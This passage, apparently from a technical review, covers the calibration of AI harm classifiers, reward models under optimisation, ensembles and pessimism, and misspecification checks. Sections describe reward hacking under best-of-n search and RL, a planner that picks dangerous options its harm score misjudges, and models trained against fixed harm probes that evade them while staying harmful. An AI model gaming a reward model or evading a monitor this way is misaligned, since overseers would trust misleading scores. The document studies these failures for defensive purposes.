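WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on the same set of adversarial requests. Most of that ECE must come from underconfident bins, where WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfident bins can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. Underconfident bins must therefore account for at least 21 of the 35 points. The attacks may have pushed many scores towards 0.5 without pushing them past it.

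Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show some progress. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to be robust to changes in wording cut their ECE on BeaverTails by 35% to 40%, leaving values of 0.23 to 0.29. Those are still worse than most of the averages from 2024.

The lowest figure comes from a different kind of classifier. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard on a language model that fills in hidden words. It hides part of a text and measures how well the model restores it under the label "unsafe" and under the label "safe". The score is

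s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe),

and σ(s) is the probability of harm if harmful and harmless texts are equally common. Its average ECE was 8.75%, the lowest of the 13 classifiers in the comparison, while Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest at ranking, had 13.84%. The benchmarks differ from those of 2024, so the improvement on the earlier 11.4% and 14.4% is only approximate. The comparison also comes from LLaDA-Guard's own developers.

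General-purpose language models are often worse calibrated than dedicated classifiers. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general models and four safety classifiers on the same items, drawn from seven benchmarks, with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. The average ECE was 13% for the safety classifiers and 20.5% for the general models, excluding a benchmark of moral judgements and any benchmark that overlapped with a classifier's training data. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the general models, classified 79.5% of the items correctly and had an ECE of 19.5%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 99%.

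A low ECE does not make a good moderator. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 12.7%, almost the lowest of the six, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Its ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, so the overall figure of 36.8% described neither group well. (Calibration within groups is also a way to detect a wrong model, as a later section explains.)

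Some developers now train for calibration directly. *ProbGuard* (2026) fits a classifier to risks estimated from a language model's output probabilities after the first few tokens of an answer. Its version of ECE groups predictions by predicted risk, so very low and very high risks no longer share a bin. But the lowest of its ten equal bins runs from 0 to 10%, which is too wide to check calibration at a threshold of 1%.

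### Temperature scaling

A developer can also correct the probabilities of an existing classifier. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, the temperature T. The developer collects labelled inputs not used in training and computes the score s for each, which is the classifier's output before the sigmoid σ. The developer then chooses the T that makes the labels most probable when the harm probability is σ(s/T), and uses σ(s/T) from then on.

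A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. The best temperatures for Hu's six general models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 2.7, a predicted probability of 99% becomes 85%, and at 9.0 it becomes 62%. Temperature scaling reduced the models' expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Temperature scaling divides the score s by a positive number T. This never changes the sign of s, so no input's probability crosses 0.5. It also preserves the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. Hu's conclusion that temperature scaling leaves the false-flag and miss rates unchanged is true only at a threshold of 0.5. With T = 2.7, a raw probability of about 0.0004% becomes 1% after scaling, so a system that flags at 1% will flag some inputs that it would have let through before scaling.

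Scaling cannot separate inputs that have the same score. The logistic fit in the four-ingredient example is already perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 1% it flags all six pairs, four of them wrongly. Recalibration cannot prevent this.

A single temperature also cannot correct a classifier that is biased towards one verdict. After scaling, Llama 3.1 8B still flags 85% of Hu's harmless items at a threshold of 0.5, only with less confidence. Correcting the bias requires adding a constant to the score.

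### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration estimates such a constant without labelled data. The developer gives the classifier an input with no content, such as a single space, and records the probabilities it assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". For each real input, the developer divides the probability of each verdict by the recorded probability of that verdict, then rescales the two results so that they sum to 1.

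Llama Guard, for example, gives a single space a 75.5% probability of being safe and a 24.5% probability of being unsafe. If a request gets 40% for "unsafe", the division gives 0.40/0.245 = 1.63 for "unsafe" and 0.60/0.755 = 0.79 for "safe". Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives a 67% probability of harm. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can move an input across 0.5, but it doesn't change the ranking of inputs because it shifts every score s by the same amount.

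Liu and colleagues tested both methods. The table gives average ECE in percent for four of their classifiers. MD-Judge handles only answers.

| Classifier | Input | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Requests | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Requests | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| WildGuard | Requests | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard | Answers | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
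| Llama Guard 3 | Answers | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| WildGuard | Answers | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| MD-Judge | Answers | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Contextual calibration helped five of the six classifiers that handle requests, but made seven of the nine worse on answers. WildGuard gives an input of a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction turns a 5% probability of harm into 91%. This raised WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 33.8% to 58.7%. On HarmBench its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1%, but every request there is harmful, so a correction that pushes everything towards "unsafe" is bound to reduce the error.

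Temperature scaling improved the calibration of eight of the nine classifiers on answers, though by far less than it did for Hu's models. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks, whereas Hu fitted and tested on two halves of the same pool. This difference suggests that a temperature fitted on one kind of input often transfers poorly to another, although the two studies also used different classifiers.

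### Calibration depends on how common harm is

Even a perfect correction on a benchmark can be badly wrong in use, because harm is much rarer in ordinary traffic. If s is calibrated for equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, and a share π of real traffic is harmful, the log-odds of harm in traffic are

s + ln(π / (1 − π)).

A probability calibrated on a benchmark can be corrected for the rate of harm in real traffic if the harmful inputs in traffic resemble those in the benchmark, and likewise the harmless ones. When half the benchmark's inputs are harmful but only one in 10,000 is harmful in traffic, a benchmark probability of 99% becomes a real probability of about 1%. A developer who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false flag should then set the threshold on the benchmark score at about 99%, not 1%.

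Hu's cost formula shows the effect of leaving the threshold at 0.5. With false-flag rate FA, miss rate Miss, and a miss λ times as costly as a false flag, the average cost per input is

R = (1 − π)·FA + π·λ·Miss.

Suppose 1% of inputs are harmful. If a miss and a false alarm count equally, the average loss per input is 0.10 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.19 for Qwen2.5-32B, but only 0.01 for flagging nothing. If a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the average loss is 0.27 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.63 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.99 for flagging nothing. The best model depends on how the errors are weighted, and with equal weights none of the models is worth using at its default threshold.

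### Ranking and strict false-flag limits

Good calibration and good ranking are separate properties. A predictor that gives every input the base rate of harm is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Multiplying a good predictor's log-odds by ten ruins its calibration and leaves its AUROC unchanged.

In tests by Lek and colleagues on ToxicChat, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the best ranking performance, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 90.5, compared with 84.5 for LLaDA-Guard. At a threshold of 0.5, however, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 69.0 and LLaDA-Guard had 77.6. A better threshold might reverse that result.

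A developer can avoid probabilities altogether by setting the threshold so that it flags a fixed share of harmless examples, such as 1%. This requires no calibration, but the examples must resemble real traffic, and thresholds from ordinary data failed badly on Schwarz's matched pairs. (Methods that guarantee an error rate belong to the discussion of safety margins.)

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with nine billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-flag rate. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would mean catching about 44%.

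The shortfall came from harmless prompts that look harmful. The harmless set combined 500 prompts from Alpaca with 250 from XSTest, which supplied the look-alikes. With only the Alpaca prompts as the harmless set, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts, depending on their source. With only the XSTest prompts, it caught 15% to 31%. A 1% limit allows only seven or eight false flags among 750 harmless prompts, so a few high-scoring look-alikes can force a high threshold for all prompts. In traffic with fewer look-alikes, the same classifier would catch more harmful prompts at the same limit.

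The study's own harm directions did better. They are linear probes fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts by maximising a smooth version of AUROC. Across 12 models, they averaged an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at the same limit. A simpler mean-difference direction, like Schwarz's, had an AUROC of 0.975 but caught only 70.6%.

A strict limit also magnifies the loss in performance when a developer updates the underlying model but keeps the old predictor. In the study, the mean-difference direction from Gemma 3's base model had an AUROC of 0.922 when applied to the chat version, compared with 0.979 for a direction fitted to the chat version. Under the strict limit, the base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for the fitted one.

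### Fitted boundaries and class means on new data

Training a boundary to separate the classes sharply can make it less reliable on new data. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared two ways of scoring prompts from the activations at every layer of nine language models. At each layer, the first method measures whether a prompt is closer to the average harmful or the average harmless training example, and the second fits a logistic regression. Both then combine the results across layers.

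Three of the seven benchmarks, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, were chosen in advance as hard cases. For each of the last three rows of the table, a different one of these was left out of the training data. "Separation" is the distance between the average harmful and harmless scores, relative to the spread of the scores.

| Test | Class means | Fitted boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all seven benchmarks | 0.883 | 0.950 |
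| AUROC, hard benchmarks present in training | 0.836 | 0.881 |
| AUROC, hard benchmarks absent from training | 0.837 | 0.825 |
| Harmful prompts caught at 5% false flags, same setting | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| Share of training separation kept, same setting | 94.5% | 30.8% |

Fitted boundaries were clearly better on hard cases of a familiar kind. Class means were slightly better only on hard benchmarks that were new to the probe. Class means kept nearly all of their separation but started with much less, so the large difference in the last row produces only a small difference in AUROC.

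Sim and Park also examined the 30% of prompts whose scores from the best single-layer probe were closest to the 0.5 boundary. On these prompts the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.941 overall, and caught under 8% of the harmful ones at a 1% false-flag rate. Some of this drop is inevitable, because the selection excludes the prompts with the most extreme scores. Using fitted boundaries from all layers raised the AUROC on the same prompts to 0.827, so the activations held information that the single-layer score did not use.

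When a predictor separates the classes less well on new benchmarks, its calibration can also be ruined. Suppose a fitted score is calibrated on its training data, and the scores in each class follow a bell curve of the same width. On new data, the distance between the two averages shrinks to 31% of its original size, but the midpoint, the spread and the share of harmful inputs stay the same. The true log-odds are then 31% of the stated ones, so the true probability is about 80% when the predictor gives 99%, and about 20% when it gives 1%. Dividing the stated log-odds by a temperature of about 3.2 would correct this, but the developer needs labelled examples of the new inputs to find that value.

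## Reward and cost models under optimisation

The tests so far measured how well a predictor scored inputs that were not selected using its scores. Reward and cost models often influence which outputs people see, because a system produces many answers or plans and keeps or reinforces the ones that score best. This selection favours outputs with high true value, but it also favours outputs that the predictor overrates.

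### How a search selects for errors

Best-of-n selection is a simple search of this kind. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Each score is s = q + e, where q is the true value of the answer and e is the reward model's error. Suppose q and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

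The expected error of a random answer is 0. Given that the answer has score s, its expected error is s/2, because value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores. More generally, if the true value has variance 1 and the error has variance v, a share v/(1 + v) of the winner's score is error on average.

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
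| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The search is still worthwhile here because the true value keeps rising. But the winner's score is twice its true value, and the gap between them widens with n.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a limit on this exaggeration in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If the tails of the error distribution are no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance v, the score of the winner among n candidates exceeds its true value by at most √(2v ln n) on average. This excludes any constant error shared by all answers to the prompt, which cannot affect the choice. With 100 candidates and v = 1, the limit is 3.0, compared with 1.77 in the table.

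Heavier-tailed errors can make the search counterproductive. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, scoring 10 although its true value is −2, and the rest behave as in the table. Such an answer appears about 1% of the time among 10 candidates, 10% among 100 and 63% among 1,000, and when it does, it is almost always chosen. The chosen answer's average true value is about 1.1 with 10 candidates, 1.4 with 100 and −0.4 with 1,000. A developer who checked the reward model on 300 ordinary answers would probably miss the flaw.

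Reinforcement learning applies similar pressure by changing the language model. The usual objective is the expected reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, so a smaller λ lets the model move further from the original. The optimal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to isolate the effect of errors. Before rescaling, a reward that is 1 too high multiplies an answer's probability by an extra factor of e^(1/λ), which is 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

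They conclude that the loss of true reward grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. This exponential growth can hold only up to a point, because the loss cannot exceed the range of the true reward. Once overrated answers dominate, little further loss is possible.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculated the largest score gain any method could achieve for a given divergence from the original model. Best-of-n came close to this maximum on a safety task and a summarisation task, while three common training methods fell well short. Best-of-n is therefore a reasonable model of strong optimisation, although reaching the high end took almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

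### A planner that picks only dangerous pairs

Errors in a harm score can have the same effect even if the system is not optimised to lower it. An agent might make plans that each use two of the four ingredients from the earlier example. The harm predictor is the logistic fit, which gives all six pairs a score of 1/3, although only AB and CD are harmful. The developer allows plans with scores up to 0.4. If the agent chose pairs at random, a third of its plans would be harmful, as predicted.

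Now suppose that the dangerous pairs are more useful for the agent's task. All six plans pass the check, so the agent chooses the most useful, which is AB or CD. Predicted harm is still 33%, but actual harm is 100%.

A weaker preference for usefulness has a milder effect. As in the formula for reinforcement learning, suppose the agent chooses each pair with probability proportional to e^(u/λ), where u is the pair's usefulness. If the dangerous pairs are more useful by d, the share of harmful plans is 2e^(d/λ) / (2e^(d/λ) + 4).

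| Advantage of dangerous pairs, d/λ | Predicted harm | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 33% | 79% |
| 5 | 33% | 99% |

The predictor was perfectly calibrated on random pairs, and nothing about it has changed. A stricter threshold would only block all six pairs.

Whether the score overstates or understates harm depends on how usefulness relates to the harm the score leaves out. If the dangerous pairs were less useful, the agent would choose only harmless ones and the score would overstate the harm. The opposite case, where the dangerous pairs are more useful and the score understates the harm, seems common enough to worry about, since a plan that skips a safety check is often faster or cheaper than one that includes it.

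### Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero

The planner's developer at least had a score with a meaningful scale. Many reward and cost models lack one because they learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two answers A and B, this model sets

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where r is the reward. The Safe RLHF cost model described earlier has the same form.

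People normally compare answers to the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that these comparisons therefore leave a separate constant undetermined in the scores for each prompt. Suppose two answers to a baking prompt have costs of 3 and 2, and two answers to a prompt about poisons have costs of −1 and −2. With a threshold of 0, the system flags only the baking answers. Subtracting 4 from the baking costs and adding 4 to the poison costs reverses all four decisions without changing the predicted comparison within either pair.

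These constants matter when a developer applies one threshold to all prompts, but not when a system only chooses among answers to one prompt.

The size of the difference between two reward scores can be arbitrary. If every annotator prefers answer A to answer B, the model's fit keeps improving as the gap between their scores grows, without limit. The final gap therefore depends on how long training ran and how strongly it penalised large scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that a reward model can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss perfectly and still be arbitrarily far from the true reward. They suggest asking people how much better one answer is, as well as which is better.

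### The case for absolute labels

Safe RLHF sets the cost model's zero point by adding safety labels to the comparisons. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* for dropping the comparisons entirely, because they can overwhelm the labels.

Their toy example has two safe answers. One has a fixed cost of −0.9, and people consistently judge the other slightly more harmful. If there are N comparisons and K safety labels, the best cost C for the more harmful answer satisfies

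N · (1 − σ(C + 0.9)) = K · σ(C).

The left side of the equation is the upward push from the comparisons, and the right side is the downward pull from the labels. Five answers give ten possible comparisons, so Pandit and colleagues set N/K = 2. The solution is then slightly above 0.1, so a safe answer falls on the unsafe side of zero.

This calculation is a weaker objection to Safe RLHF than it looks. In the Safe RLHF training objective, which Pandit and colleagues quote, every comparison comes with a safety label for each of its two answers. The more harmful answer therefore gets one label for each comparison it appears in, and N/K is 1. The solution is then C = −0.45, which is on the safe side. The example still shows a risk for objectives in which comparisons outnumber labels.

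Their own cost model is a seven-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,500 answers that people labelled safe or unsafe. An answer counts as unsafe if it could assist malicious use, whatever the user's apparent intent. To compare this model with Safe RLHF's cost model, they scored the same 1,000 answers with both and had human experts check the results. The two error rates below are bounds implied by the published counts.

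| Cost model | Marked safe | Of these, truly safe | Of these, unsafe | False-flag rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute labels | 786 | 714 | 72 | at most 23% | at least 25% |
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 | at least 88% | at most 11% |

The new model is clearly more usable than Safe RLHF's, which flagged nearly everything, but it let through nine times as many unsafe answers. Without an AUROC, we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better ranking and how much from a better-placed zero threshold. The two models were also trained on different data.

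On answers to XSTest prompts, the new cost model scored 0.91 to 0.96 on a measure of correct decisions, compared with 0.07 to 0.32 for Safe RLHF's model and 0.89 to 0.92 for human judges. This supports the complaint that the older model reacts to alarming words. In one example, that model marked as unsafe an answer that advised calling a locksmith.

Pandit and colleagues then trained a language model against their cost model. People compared its answers with those of the Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts, many of them attempts to get around safeguards. Counting ties as half, they preferred the new model's answers 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. Some of this gain may come from a change in the penalty for harm rather than from the new cost model. Safe RLHF continually adjusts the weight on harm during training, while the new method subtracts a fixed multiple of any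 average cost above the limit.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about this fixed penalty. If rewards never exceed R in absolute value, a penalty weight of at least R/ε keeps the average cost at the optimum within ε of its limit. The guarantee applies only to the cost model's score. The planner above meets a limit of 1/3 on predicted harm exactly, even though all of its plans are harmful.

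### Ensembles and shared errors

Averaging several reward models is a natural defence against a search that exploits the errors of one. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023 with T5 language models of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, all small by current standards. They trained five models from scratch at each size, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

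The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, but they often disagreed under optimisation. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for answers from a helpful assistant.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model at these rates:

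| Scores used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The larger judge was trained on the same human comparisons, so it could share some of the errors. Judging the answers with a separate language model revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made them worse.

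Some errors survived in every ensemble. About 8% of the assistant answers in the training data contained lists. This share rose to about 50% after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, and also after training against each of three of its five members alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes.

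Two theoretical results from 2026 explain this pattern. Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat the reward models as independent draws from one training process, whose average output is r̄. A language model optimised against the mean of n reward models approaches the true performance of one optimised against r̄ as n grows, and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore solves the problem if r̄ equals the true reward, but if the training process is biased, a larger ensemble reproduces that bias more closely.

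The theorem describes a limit, and small ensembles may be far from it. In the worst case, the constant in front of 1/√n is e^(2R/λ)/λ, where R bounds the size of the rewards. For R = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is about 5 billion.

Afrin and Shihab give a formula that is easier to apply to small ensembles. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

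σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.6, five judges reduce the variance to 0.68σ², which makes them worth about 1.5 independent judges. Adding more cannot bring the variance below 0.6σ². Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real reward models were also worth about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel, so the four may be worth more than that.

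In another test, panels of judges chose among 32 candidate answers to each school mathematics problem with a known solution. Averaging five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single judge. But the panel chose correctly on only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the candidates.

Averaging several linear scores does not help with the four-ingredient rule, because the mean is another linear score and fails for the same reason as each of them. Taking the largest score can work, as the safety polytope showed, but only if training makes the scores cover different cases.

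### Pessimism and its premise

A more cautious approach, called pessimism, lowers the reward for answers whose predicted reward is uncertain, so that the search is less likely to select them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives several common versions of pessimism from one formula.

They replace the single reward for each answer with a probability distribution p over possible rewards, for example the scores from an ensemble. An imaginary adversary may swap p for any other distribution Q, but pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

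r_pess = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β · ln E_p[e^(−r/β)].

The adversary's best Q is p reweighted by e^(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula simplifies to μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose eight members of an ensemble give an answer a reward of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

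| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Bell-curve formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

The result approaches the ensemble mean as β increases and the lowest member's score as β decreases. The common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance follows from assuming that the members' scores are normally distributed. At β = 0.1, this rule subtracts too much, giving a reward below that of any member. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also poor, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

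Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, β · ln E_p[e^(r/β)], in which uncertainty raises the reward. Either formula is mathematically valid, so choosing the pessimistic one is a decision to guard against the worst case. For a cost model the signs reverse, so caution means a higher estimate of harm.

Pessimism helps only if uncertainty is high where the reward model is wrong, which is a reasonable assumption when the errors come from too little data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper's variant, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate subsets, trains one model on each, and bases each answer's probability on the lowest that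 any of the models assigns it. An answer that gets a high probability from only one model, perhaps because of a few odd comparisons, becomes unlikely.

PEPO's shortfall relative to any other policy provably depends on how well the data cover that policy's answers. Ordinary DPO may need good coverage of every possible answer, including bad ones. In experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose and then fell during training, while PEPO's, with two or three ensemble members, rose and levelled off. On two of the models, adding more members worsened results because each member learned from less data.

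Barla and colleagues' proof assumes that the lists of prompts and answers are finite and that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Their guarantee that pessimism can handle sampling error therefore does not extend to misspecification.

Disagreement among the judges measures only the errors that they do not share. If every judge scores long answers one point too high, the scores are exactly the same as if long answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that the scores alone cannot distinguish any such shared error from true quality.

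If the errors of J judges have equal variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, with no constant differences between judges, the average disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. For five judges with ρ = 0.9, disagreement is only 0.08σ², while the error of the mean has variance 0.92σ². With independent errors, disagreement is 0.8σ² and the error of the mean has variance 0.2σ². The judges with correlated errors therefore agree more, but their average is less reliable.

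The four-ingredient example is an extreme case. With enough balanced data, every logistic fit gives AB a harm score of 1/3, although the correct score is 1. An ensemble of these fits therefore has no variance to penalise.

Experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Gleave and Irving (2022), cited by Afrin and Shihab, found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. When Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on mathematics problems, using the minimum score or penalising disagreement did not reliably select better answers than using the plain mean. Eisenstein and colleagues also found little difference between cautious rules and the mean. They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimisation tends to lead.

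### Training a model against harm probes

A developer can also optimise a language model against a probe on the model's activations. The model may then learn to evade the probe while remaining harmful. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests this on two models that comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and an early Mistral 7B.

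At each of 50 training steps, the model writes answers to harmful and harmless prompts, and a probe gives each token a score z, positive for harmful. Training lowers the average of max(0, 1 + z), which pushes the activations to the safe side of the boundary, towards scores of −1 or lower. A penalty on changes to ordinary answers protects the model's other abilities. The experiment compares a single linear probe with a nonlinear polytope of 16 constraints, and fixed probes with probes updated after every step.

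When a model was trained against fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 for how far answers assist with harmful requests. The activations for both harmful and harmless answers had moved across the fixed boundary, so the threshold no longer distinguished them, although the two groups were still separable.

Updating the probes on the model's current activations prevented this evasion, and the model became substantially less harmful with little loss of general ability. The linear probe's weights rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training.

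Linear and nonlinear probes gave similar trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability. The nonlinear polytope had some advantage, especially on Llama, although both kinds of probe had detected harm about equally well before training. On Mistral, the number of limits made little difference. In a parallel experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B, having several limits helped more than nonlinearity did. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with the nonlinear polytope and 75% with a polytope of linear limits.

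Harm was still easy to detect from the activations after training. Linear probes fitted from scratch to the models trained with updated probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, they had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. On a harder set of prompts that pressure the model to lie, detection was already weak before training, with an AUROC of 0.73, and fell to between 0.69 and 0.72.

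New probes did just as well on the models that had evaded a fixed probe. A high AUROC after refitting therefore shows that the information is still there, but not that training has made the model safer. Refitting requires labelled examples, and a developer who kept using the original probe would have seen only reassuring scores. The labelled texts in these tests did not come from the trained models, so the results are weaker evidence of how well a new probe would detect harm in those models' own answers.

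The models trained against updated harm probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, which is not quite what a developer would want. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were garbled, particularly from Mistral. The probe loss rewards activations that look harmless to the probe, and a clear refusal is only one of many ways to produce them.

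## Detecting that a harm predictor is wrong

Anyone who relies on a harm predictor needs to know which available model fits the data best and whether it fits well enough. Training and most uncertainty measures address only the first question.

Suppose a developer is comparing two models of the pair AB from the four-ingredient example. One gives AB a 1/3 chance of being harmful and the other gives it 1/10. The developer then gets ten labelled cases of AB, all harmful. This outcome is about 169,000 times as probable under the first model as under the second, so a developer who started with equal odds should now prefer the first to the second with over 99.999% confidence. But even under the first model, ten harmful cases in a row had a probability of only 1 in 59,049, which is strong evidence that both models are wrong.

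Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that standard uncertainty estimates have this gap too. Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate how much predictions would vary with the training data or the random seed. They leave out approximation error, the distance between the truth and the best model in the class. This error can disappear for very flexible networks, but limited data and regularisation still bias them. The usual estimates omit that bias as well.

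A model that estimates the noise in its data tends to include its own bias in that estimate. In one example, an ensemble of neural networks failed to follow a rapidly oscillating curve in a region with almost no noise. Its noise estimate there was too high, while its estimate of its own uncertainty stayed low. The logistic fit to the four ingredients has the same problem. It gives AB a score of 1/3, as if the outcome were random, although AB is always harmful, and an ensemble of such fits would agree on that score.

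### Corrections that a robot's model cannot explain

Bobu and colleagues built the second question into a robot's learning. In their experiments, a robot arm carries a cup along a path that minimises a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table. When a person pushes the arm onto a different path, the robot changes its weights to favour that path. This goes wrong if the person cares about something that the features leave out. For example, someone who wants the arm to stay farther from them may push it away and slightly down. If the robot has no feature for distance from people, it learns to carry cups closer to the table.

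Their method checks how efficient the push was. The robot computes the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. Suppose ‖u‖² is 10. If ‖u*‖² is 9, β̂ is 3.5 and the known features explain the push well. If ‖u*‖² is only 1, β̂ is 0.39, and most of the effort probably went into something the robot does not represent.

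Bobu and colleagues convert β̂ into a probability that a push is relevant, meaning that it concerns a known feature. To do this, they told 12 people what to correct, recorded their pushes, and fitted one distribution of β̂ to the relevant pushes and another to the irrelevant ones. The robot makes the full update if a push is certainly relevant and no update if it is certainly irrelevant.

In the recorded pushes, β̂ was significantly higher for relevant corrections (p = 0.0017). Twelve people then corrected the robot on four tasks, using both the new method and one that learned from every push. On the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method kept the robot's path significantly closer to the ideal one (p = 0.001). The methods did not detectably differ on the other two tasks (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the new method, but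 not better task completion.

The method limits the damage from a missing feature but doesn't identify the feature. It also becomes less likely to detect a missing feature as the model gets more flexible. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) notes that a flexible model can often fit an input it has misinterpreted, and then treats the remaining mismatch as slight noise. More inputs eventually expose the problem, because no single hypothesis fits them all.

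Harm predictors are harder to check this way because a harm label is only a yes or a no. A push has a size and a direction, so a single push can be implausible under every hypothesis the robot has. But one harmful case of AB is unsurprising if the model gives AB a 1/3 probability of harm, so a developer needs several labels for the same kind of input.

### Low confidence and distance from the training data

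Low confidence is a convenient warning sign because measuring it requires no labels. In the balanced four-ingredient example, 1/3 is the least confident score, so a reviewer checking the least confident cases would see AB and CD, along with four harmless pairs. But when AB was ten times as common in training, the fit gave CD a score of 0.07, so a reviewer checking uncertain cases could easily miss it. Low confidence can also be correct, as when attackers and legitimate users send the same request equally often.

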